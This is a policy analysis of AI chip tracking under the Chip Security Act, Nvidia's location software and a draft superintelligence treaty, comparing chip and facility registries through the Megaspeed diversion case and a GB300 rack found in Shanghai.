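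Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is concerned that the audits need not be random or at short notice, because the March text, like the June one, calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman is a blogger who supports the Act and says they have no legal experience. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones, because site operators can prepare for a visit they expect. Commerce could fix this in its rules without a change to the Act.

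The deadlines are fairly slow. The last column below assumes that the measure becomes law in December 2026.

| Deadline in the June 2026 text | What Commerce would do | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for covered chips | December 2027 |
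| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess possible improvements and report on them | From December 2028 |
| Two years after completing an assessment | Decide whether to require the improvements | As late as December 2030 for the first assessment |

The original 2025 bill would have required a mechanism within 180 days, as Rehman notes, and the first assessment of improvements within one year. The longer schedule gives companies more time to test the technology, but they could export another year's production before the requirement takes effect. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

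The reporting duty has also become weaker. Under the March committee text, the final rule had to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this requirement. If it does, companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, and the duty would also cover evidence of tampering. The duty would apply even when nobody had evidence of smuggling. Without that duty, a company could know for months that it could not locate 500 chips, and this rule would not require it to tell BIS.

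The June text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to create something close to a chip registry. The department could record each covered chip's location and current end user, and could require information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding exported chips. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because governments could later use it to verify an international treaty. A compulsory record would also give officials something to compare the location checks with.

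Violations would carry the same penalties as other export control violations. Commerce could waive the requirements only after finding that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and that its other export control powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

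### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Supporters hope to pass the measure as part of the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

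Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed to include three bills in the defense bill: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Leaders expected to release the defense bill within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it, and the final wording may differ from the June text.

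The measures have opponents on the right as well as in industry. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to leave them out because they could harm the US chip industry. When lawmakers moved to add the three measures in July, Beijing called US chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

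### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has built its own location check into Fleet Intelligence, software that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use. Customers install the software themselves. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), it is free and open source, monitors the health of the hardware, and uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered it. It estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Chinascope, relaying a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, puts the accuracy of these estimates at about the level of ordinary internet location services.

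Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and that staff will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to check that products are where they should be. But 100,000 is only about a quarter of the number of chips at the Abilene campus. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start, which models it will include or what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. The software relies on signed identity reports, which work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Periodic audits with the tool would also not let BIS track the chips' locations continuously.

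Even so, the requirement may spread tracking faster than the Act would. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Providers that depend on Nvidia for their next order have a strong reason to agree. But Nvidia can also relax its own conditions, and it earns money from the customers it is supposed to check.

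There is still little public evidence on how well location checks perform. Researchers have demonstrated the ping method on H100s, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which shows that the basic method works on real hardware. Nvidia's 100,000 chips show that companies can install such software widely. But neither is a published field test. A convincing test would place chips at sites unknown to the people running the pings, compare their estimates with the true locations, and then check how well the system works when someone tries to mislead it.

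### Security, sales and feasibility

Critics worry first that tracking would make the chips less secure. Nvidia has said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products, and Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, after the Act's introduction. Supporters reply that a ping requires no backdoor, kill switch or spyware, because it only measures a delay and checks a signature. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the Act would allow on-site audits instead for data centers kept offline for security.

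The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the legal protection when it says that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. Under the June text, nothing in the measure "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The clause does not prohibit companies from adding kill switches, and a separate clause preserves Commerce's powers under other laws.

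Foreign customers may also wonder what laws will follow. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips and verify the licence before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the plan in its summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. Under such a law, a customer that lost its licence could lose the use of its chips, which is close to what critics of kill switches fear. The Chip Security Act would not do this, but a customer who expects a chip to last five years might reasonably consider both bills.

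Any software that answers outside messages can also contain bugs that attackers might exploit. The June text requires Commerce to examine whether improved mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. Open-source code reduces this risk somewhat, because customers can inspect it before they install it. The risk seems manageable for a small program that only signs messages, but it would grow if governments asked the program to do more.

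The objection about lost sales is harder to settle. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were burdensome and might not achieve their goals. Critics fear that foreign governments would distrust tracked American chips and buy from Huawei instead, leaving the United States with less influence over where AI chips go.

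Supporters can answer that tracking may also help companies sell. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend ways to loosen export rules for countries that buy chips with these mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin, the sales chief of a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US compliance rules were "another hurdle" that could slow business with honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval.

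Neither side has published a good estimate of the effect on sales. But the argument against the Act is weaker than it was in 2025, because many foreign customers will now face Nvidia's own tracking requirement whether or not Congress acts. If location checks are going to drive buyers away from Nvidia, some should start leaving soon, and whether they do would be better evidence than either side has now.

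The industry's public and private statements about feasibility seem to conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that when he held technical discussions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America.

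Foster sponsors the bill and is describing private conversations, so his account should not carry too much weight alone, but other evidence supports it. Nvidia has publicly acknowledged that it could develop a system to transmit limited information on a chip's location, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute and a former firmware engineer at Intel, expects that Nvidia would need only a firmware update (a change to the low-level software that runs the chip) and that this would take little work. Transformer cites estimates from IAPS researchers that the update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months.

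Critics in 2025 pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. The June text largely avoids this problem because it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It would also allow audits where pings didn't work. It is therefore hard to argue that it would be infeasible to do a basic check of which country a chip is in, especially now that Nvidia is distributing software that does roughly this. A better criticism is that nobody has shown publicly how often the checks would raise false alarms across a million chips, or how well they would hold up against a government that wanted to defeat them.

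### Which chips tracking would cover

Chip tracking works best for new chips from companies that cooperate, and is harder for chips that companies have already sold. The Act's requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stayed with the same owner in Malaysia could remain outside the requirement indefinitely. The June text might still let Commerce include such a chip in its optional record, because that power is not limited to exports after the Act becomes law.

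Some older chips could also join a ping system. The H100 demonstration suggests that the hardware is capable of it, but the owner would have to install the software, and Fleet Intelligence's signed reports don't support that generation. Nvidia and its distributors could start the registry by supplying the names of the original buyers, but that list would already be out of date for chips that have been resold. People holding smuggled chips in China are also unlikely to register them.

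Chips from Chinese companies leave a larger gap in any worldwide total. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips in China, and the United States has no practical way to make them report domestic sales or to make their chips respond to American pings. In 2025 Transformer wrote about reported Chinese efforts to triple AI chip production in 2026. The June text would have Commerce assess each year how competitive foreign chips are, but these assessments would not show who holds the chips. A registry could include Chinese chips only if China took part, probably under an international agreement that also covered American chips.

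This gap matters less for export controls, because a US agency trying to find diverted Nvidia chips doesn't need a list of Huawei's customers. It matters a great deal for a treaty that limits total computing power, because a country could fully account for its imported chips while building a large stock of domestically made ones.

A registry based on sales would miss many of the chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs. The June text is based instead on exports and on a chip's technical classification, whoever designed it, so it could cover a sufficiently powerful TPU that Google sent to its own data center abroad. Google would probably prefer to provide periodic statements that all its chips are accounted for, an option that suits a US company that controls its hardware from installation to disposal.

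The June text would impose no requirements on any chips inside the United States. It would not cover the roughly 400,000 chips at Abilene or most of the sites in Epoch AI's database. This is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about which American companies could train a very large model, and a domestic chip registry would need a separate law.

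## The case for keeping both records

A list of sites can't identify a resold chip, and a chip registry starts out missing many chips that companies sold years ago. Researchers who design complete verification systems therefore tend to use both. The most detailed design is a draft treaty from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be developed safely.

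Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. Their clauses on records are still worth studying, because a treaty with looser limits would need most of them.

### How the draft treaty combines sites and chips

Article II requires governments to declare any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Seven B300s, or less than two full trays, would exceed the threshold on computing power alone. The rule would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

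The threshold of 16 H100s comes from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run would be impractically slow for a group that stayed below the threshold.

That protection would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Keeping the same protection would mean lowering the threshold to about five H100s after one year and to fewer than two after two years. A list of sites would then have to include ordinary offices. The draft restricts research on better training methods partly to prevent this.

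Under Article V, each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them to declared sites where necessary, and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. It would therefore be a facility registry that contains chip records. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a new technical body would have to approve each move. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until that body certified their destruction.

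Large data centers could stay where they are, but clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared, monitored facilities. A university with 200 H100s, for example, would have to send them away, though it could keep using them remotely. The 120-day deadline also looks unrealistic, because officials would need two years to find all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, according to an appendix to the same draft.

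Under Article VI, monitors would track new chips until they reach a declared site, starting with the fabrication of the processor and its memory and continuing through packaging, assembly, sale and installation. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if monitors could not track its production. Sales between member countries would normally be approved, and sales to other countries would normally not.

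Tracking new chips would not be enough by itself, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. The draft therefore also requires a search for existing clusters, though not a record of every loose chip. Governments would only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone was assembling a new cluster, so anyone who bought a few chips at a time could go undetected.

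Under Article VII, inspectors would check whether the chips are there and what they are doing. They could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare the jobs they run, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. If these checks didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks.

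Article X of the treaty allows inspections of undeclared sites when there is credible evidence. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and each country could be inspected up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. That would make the records more important, because the technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments, and each could compare the records with its own intelligence without the other's permission.

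The appendix on finding chips explains how the records would support each other. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would use sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors to find owners who had not reported. The table shows how useful Scher and colleagues expect several methods to be for international verification, by cluster size in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
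|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | Very | No rating | No rating | No rating |

Methods that look for buildings stop working below about 1,000 H100-equivalents, while sales records remain useful down to 16. These ratings are judgements, not test results. Oddly, for clusters of 100 or fewer, the draft rates sales records as less useful to domestic officials than to foreign inspectors, although the domestic officials would have more complete records.

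### What one check catches when another fails

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Officials have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. Six "layers" of checks would each cover all four tasks, so that one layer could fail without leaving a task uncovered.

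Suppose an operator declares that a cluster is answering customers' questions when it is training a banned model. With the on-chip layer, the chips would sign a certificate of the work they had done. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, so the operator might be able to forge one. Devices that intercept data passing between chips could still pick up traffic that doesn't fit the declared work. If the operator defeated those as well, power sensors might show that the chips were using more electricity than the declared work required.

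The other three layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence, which all rely on people. They could expose the false declaration directly. They also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because anyone who wanted to tamper with a chip's design would need help from employees who might report it.

Finding hidden clusters takes different methods. One is to make chips or servers that block prohibited work, but officials would first have to find the factories and the older hardware. Another is to check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. This could work even if the hidden chips were spread over many small sites. Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspicious buildings as a supplement because a well-hidden site might never attract suspicion.

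A more recent technical proposal shows why checks on declared sites can't replace this work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that captures all data entering and leaving a data center and stores a short, timestamped fingerprint of it. If asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This could expose undeclared work in a known cluster, but undeclared hardware is outside the paper's scope, so a government could run the system perfectly at every listed site and still learn nothing about unlisted ones.

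*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends both a registry with inspections and remote location checks. If someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it to fake the chip's location, inspectors counting serial numbers could still find that the chip was missing. If a government refused to admit inspectors, a remote check might still show which country the chip was in. Monitoring factories would catch chips that never entered the registry.

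In November 2024 the report estimated that a registry could be ready in under a year and ping-based tracking in two to four years. Nvidia released its location software sooner than that. But the report addressed attacks by the most capable governments, and nobody has shown that Nvidia's software could withstand them.

Chip records can also make a facility registry less intrusive. *Mechanisms* cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Over 80% of data center power in 2024 was used for work other than AI. Under a registry based on power alone, inspectors would visit many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. They could use chip records to identify sites they didn't need to enter.

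### What "complement" and "substitute" mean here

Two records are complements for a given purpose if having one raises the value of adding the other. They are substitutes if having one lowers it. If V is how well officials can achieve the purpose with a given set of records, the records are complements when:

V(both) − V(chip records only) > V(site records only) − V(neither)

They are substitutes when the left side is smaller. The answer is the same whichever record comes first.

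Both records can be worth keeping even if they are substitutes. To use invented numbers, if each record alone had a 50% chance of revealing a hidden cluster and the two worked independently, together they would have a 75% chance. The second record would add only 25 percentage points, half as much as the first, but a government might still think it worth paying for.

Now suppose a violator can either do undeclared work at a declared site or build a hidden cluster. Site records, with inspections, reveal only the undeclared work, and chip records reveal only the hidden cluster, each 60% of the time. If officials have only one record, a well-informed violator will choose the method it misses, and the chance of detection is zero. With both records, it is 60% whichever method the violator chooses. Baker and colleagues use the same reasoning when they say that a system's overall chance of detecting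 a violation is roughly its chance on the weakest of the four tasks.

### Three purposes, three answers

Chip records are the more useful of the two for export control, but data center records complement them, because a chip's address is more informative if officials know who runs the building. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* makes this argument in support of the Act. Its author, Kit Conklin, says officials should consider a chip's location together with the company's ownership, senior leadership and behavior, known patterns of diversion, and the data center's controls on cloud access. Conklin works for the risk and compliance firm Exiger, which might benefit from more screening of this kind.

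Conklin describes the risk that a chip goes to Malaysia, as approved, but ends up in a data center there that belongs to a hostile company. A ping would not reveal the problem, because the chip is in the right country. A site entry naming the owner and operator could give officials a reason to investigate. Chip records would make that entry more useful, because officials could then check whether the operator was supposed to have those chips.

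The United States would struggle to build a complete facility registry. It can demand information from foreign companies that want American chips, as it did in the Validated End User program, but it can't make operators in China register. A registry would therefore help most with buyers in third countries, where smugglers often set up shell companies.

For domestic oversight of large training runs, the two records are closer to substitutes. A regulator mainly needs to know who has enough computing power to train a very large model. Officials could learn most of this from a list of data centers with their owners and chip counts. They could also learn it from a complete chip registry by adding up the chips recorded for each owner and address. Once a government had either record, it would gain less from adding the other.

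*Mechanisms* accepts that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic rules, because companies are less likely than a rival government to hide entire sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes a similar distinction about measuring how much computing a chip does. It favors counters already on the chips for cooperative domestic providers, and separate processors in tamper-proof enclosures for international agreements.

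The main exception is a company that spreads a training run over many sites below the registry's threshold. Chip records could reveal this, but so could requiring each company to report its total holdings across all its sites, which would probably be much cheaper than a national chip registry.

The case for keeping both records is clearest in an international agreement. A government that wanted to cheat could either misuse its declared sites or hide chips elsewhere, as in the 60% example. Inspectors at a declared site can't tell how many chips never arrived there, and production records don't show how the chips were used after they arrived.

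Satellite images and sales records are both likely to give warning of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, so having one makes the other less necessary. For small clusters, though, only the sales records still work.

Baker and colleagues place less emphasis on chip records than the draft treaty does. They say declaring individual chips would help verification but is not strictly necessary, since owners could declare their clusters instead. But in practice, their plan to check a random sample of chips throughout the chips' lifetimes would need a list to sample from.

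### Cost, staff and false confidence

Keeping two records means more paperwork. BIS's estimate for its 2024 proposal works out to about 330 hours a year per company if 15 companies had to report. There seems to be no comparable estimate for a chip registry, or for both records together.

The total cost would probably depend more on the number of companies covered than on the number of forms. A registry limited to the largest clusters would affect a few companies with compliance departments, while the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would bring in many universities and start-ups. One filing can serve both records, as in Article V, which puts serial numbers in the site register. Large operators already have software that monitors each chip, so the second record might add little work for them.

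Officials may not have time to read the returns. When Conklin wrote, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and its end-use inspections had historically covered less than 1% of goods. Conklin expects location checks to produce millions of data points a day and calls for more staff to handle them. A skeptic could argue from these facts that BIS should hire inspectors before it starts another database.

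This seems right for countries where BIS can barely follow up the leads it already has. But the figures show that BIS has too few people, not that it ignores its data. A second record could save time if software compared the two and sent the officer only to sites where they disagreed. That benefit would disappear if errors in the returns produced hundreds of false alarms. In the EU's first round of energy reporting, nearly a quarter of the sites failed basic plausibility tests.

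The most serious problem is that two records can agree because the same company wrote both. Suppose one report in ten is false. If two unconnected companies report on the same chips, the chance that both reports are false is one in a hundred. If one operator writes both, the chance is still one in ten, but officials may feel much more certain than they would with one record.

The register in Article V has this weakness, because each government would supply both the site details and the serial numbers. The draft addresses it by also collecting evidence from monitors at the factories and from the companies that sold the chips. A domestic system could similarly have the server maker create the chip record and the operator create the site entry.

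The two records would become less independent as chips changed hands, since the owners would then be updating the chip records themselves. For Google's TPUs, the records might never be independent, because both would rely on Google's own reports from the start unless the companies that manufacture the chips also reported how many they had delivered.

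## The Megaspeed case and the server rack found in Shanghai

So far only one public case has enough independent records to compare data on sites, chips and owners. It concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and a server rack that appeared in Chinese loan documents in November 2026.

For more than a year, US investigators have been looking into whether Megaspeed passed advanced chips to China. They have not proved a violation or announced charges, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nobody has publicly explained how the rack reached Shanghai, or shown that Megaspeed ever owned it.

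### Who controlled Megaspeed

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the new company within four days, and Megaspeed later became its largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Neither a facility registry nor a chip registry could have helped Nvidia at that point, because a four-day-old company has no data centers to inspect or chips to track. It would have been more useful to know who controlled the company, because US export rules are stricter for a buyer with a Chinese parent than for an independent Singaporean one.

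In September 2026, C4ADS used Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership. Two months later, Singapore's government described Alice Huang as a former chief executive, chairwoman and key controller of Megaspeed. Police had looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

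A facility registry would have had a field for the owner, but companies fill it in themselves. If Megaspeed had given a registry the account that the police found inaccurate, the registry would have recorded it. Location verification wouldn't have helped either.

### More chips at the border than in the data centers

Customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 chips, roughly a third as many as at the Abilene campus. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centers, it saw tens of thousands fewer chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Ben's Bites summarised in *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Even if the difference was only 20,000, Nvidia's checks would have missed about one in seven of the imported chips.

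The gap does not prove smuggling. Nvidia may not have visited every site, or may have visited before the last deliveries. Megaspeed could have lawfully moved hardware to another company's building. Some of its purchases were also waiting to be installed, so a count of working servers would miss them. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in The New York Times in October 2025, reported that US workers had found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia.

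Customs records can reveal a gap like this but can't explain it, because they don't track chips after they cross the border. It also took investigators a long time to get customs records and sales data together. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but still had to ask Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A compulsory chip registry would already have held those records.

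A facility registry might have exposed the shortfall within months of delivery, but only if Malaysia and Indonesia had run one and had required chip counts and tenants' names. Power figures alone would have been poor evidence of where the chips were. If all 136,000 were B300s in racks like Lenovo's, they would need about 260 megawatts when running, and older chips would need less. Chips still in boxes use no power, so the figures for a half-empty data center might not show whether its missing servers were in the next warehouse or in another country.

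Location verification would have reduced the number of chips left to account for. Chips running in an undeclared Malaysian data center could have responded to a ping, showing officials that they were at least in the right region. The boxed chips would not have responded, so someone would still have had to go to Sedenak and open the boxes, or at least count them.

Reuters found further imports in shipping records from the trade-data company ImportGenius. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) recounts that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary brought in Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. Its suppliers included Giga Computing, a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which declined to comment on whether Megaspeed was a customer. The 2026 deliveries stand out because Nvidia says its own sales ended in 2025. However, "Nvidia hardware"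 can include networking equipment and less powerful chips, so these records alone don't show that anyone shipped controlled chips after those sales ended.

### From the end-use check to the blacklist

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department made the official timeline public in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. Commerce first noticed suspicious activity through its monitoring for diverted chips. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, a visit to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right party. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

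The two departments have not disclosed what the agents found, how many chips they counted or which premises they visited. The visit was presumably in Singapore, since Singaporean officers took part, and inspectors there could not have counted chips in Malaysia. A facility registry handles this kind of problem well. With one, the agents could have arrived with a list of all Megaspeed's declared sites in the region and asked Malaysian officials to visit the Malaysian ones at the same time. The check came about two years after Megaspeed was founded, and the official account of it became public 17 months later.

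Megaspeed later lost its place at its main Malaysian site. When a tenant leaves a building, its servers may go with it, stay under a new owner or go into storage, and an export control agency would want to know which. A facility registry would have recorded the new tenant at the next filing. A rule requiring notice before chips move, like the one in the draft treaty, would have forced someone to declare where the hardware was going. Pings could have shown whether working chips had left the region.

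On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In its notice, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS did not need to prove that any diversion had taken place. The companies now need a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

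The list also gives some idea of how hard it is to match company names across records:

- Two of the entries, Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies, share the alias "7Road International".
- PT Megaspeed International appears under Malaysia, although "PT" is the prefix of an Indonesian limited company.
- Apex Enterprise Solutions is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Reuters, but the notice names no parent for it. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

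Software that matched a chip registry to a facility registry by company name could miss some of these connections and report others that don't exist. It would need each company's registration number and its beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls it.

The blacklisting makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy more chips but does not help locate those it already has. Blacklisted companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they run, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. This could make tracking harder if Nvidia's location software needed an update that Megaspeed could no longer get.

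Poor records do not explain the whole delay. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "commerce has the pen". Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pushed for the listing, wants Commerce to explain why it took so long. Better data might have shortened the investigation, but it would not have made Commerce act on a case that other departments already considered strong enough.

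### How a serial number led to Malaysia

Four days after the blacklisting notice, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which has links to Alice Huang. The hardware included a GB300 NVL72, the 72-chip rack described earlier. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence. Three records, none of which anyone designed for tracking chips, connected the rack to a sale:

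1. A loan filing. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan, or about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank and pledged the rack as security. Loan documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026 included its serial number.
2. A warranty database. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the serial number in a public database and learned that Gigabyte had built the rack, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Gigabyte at first declined to identify the buyer.
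3. Gigabyte's sales records. On November 30, company spokesperson Vincent Liu told a press conference that the serial number matched a system it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025.

Gigabyte found the sale three days after reporters published their findings, and about a year after the shipment. The information needed for a basic chip registry already existed, but part of it was in Taiwan and the rest was in Shanghai, and apparently nobody had combined the two. Gigabyte said on November 30 that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

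The loan filing shows only where the borrower says its collateral is, and no inspector has publicly confirmed seeing the rack. AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) was also more cautious about the match, reporting on the day of the press conference that Gigabyte was still investigating whether this was the same rack. But an invented serial number would be unlikely to match a real GB300 sale, and Gigabyte had no obvious reason to volunteer an embarrassing connection.

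How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai is still unexplained. Gigabyte has not named the customer and says it doesn't know how the hardware reached China. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample, and EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) also reports that the shipment had a licence. If so, the government that issued the licence probably knows who the approved buyer was. C4ADS has traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, so the route would not be unusual, but that doesn't establish that this rack took it or who sent it.

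Gigabyte relied mainly on paperwork to prevent this. It requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. It believes it made further, smaller shipments to the same customer after the late-2025 delivery, and says it will stop supplying the customer if it finds a breach. Gigabyte had only a promise from the time of sale. A registry that required the buyer to confirm the rack's address every few months would at least have given officials a dated statement to check.

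A ping would have checked the rack's location more directly. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a ping from a landmark server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds to return from Shanghai, but could return from southern Malaysia in a few. A slow reply would have been a warning, though not proof, that the rack had left Malaysia. More likely, whoever moved the rack would have kept it from replying. Even then, officials could have started asking the Malaysian customer in early 2026 why 72 chips were not responding, before the rack's serial number reached a Shanghai bank.

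A facility registry would have been of little use for this rack. The rack draws 135 kilowatts, well under the EU's reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts, and no American or Malaysian registry would cover a building in Shanghai. The draft treaty sets a much lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The rack has about 180, so China would have had to declare it under the treaty.

The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. According to TechSpot, Reuters found in Chinese central bank records that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to secure financing, and had registered much of it at the same facility.

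The $270 million would buy about 8,000 chips at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, and is only about 6% of the value of its known imports. If the chips were B300s, they would draw about 15 megawatts, which is below the thresholds in both U.S. Senate bills. Nobody has shown that all of the equipment came from Megaspeed, and even if it did, it might not account for the tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia did not see.

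Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The evidence for a connection is the shared link to Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed on August 30, 2025, before Gigabyte shipped the rack. The next question is whether the Malaysian customer had any connection to Megaspeed, which Gigabyte could answer by giving investigators the customer's name.

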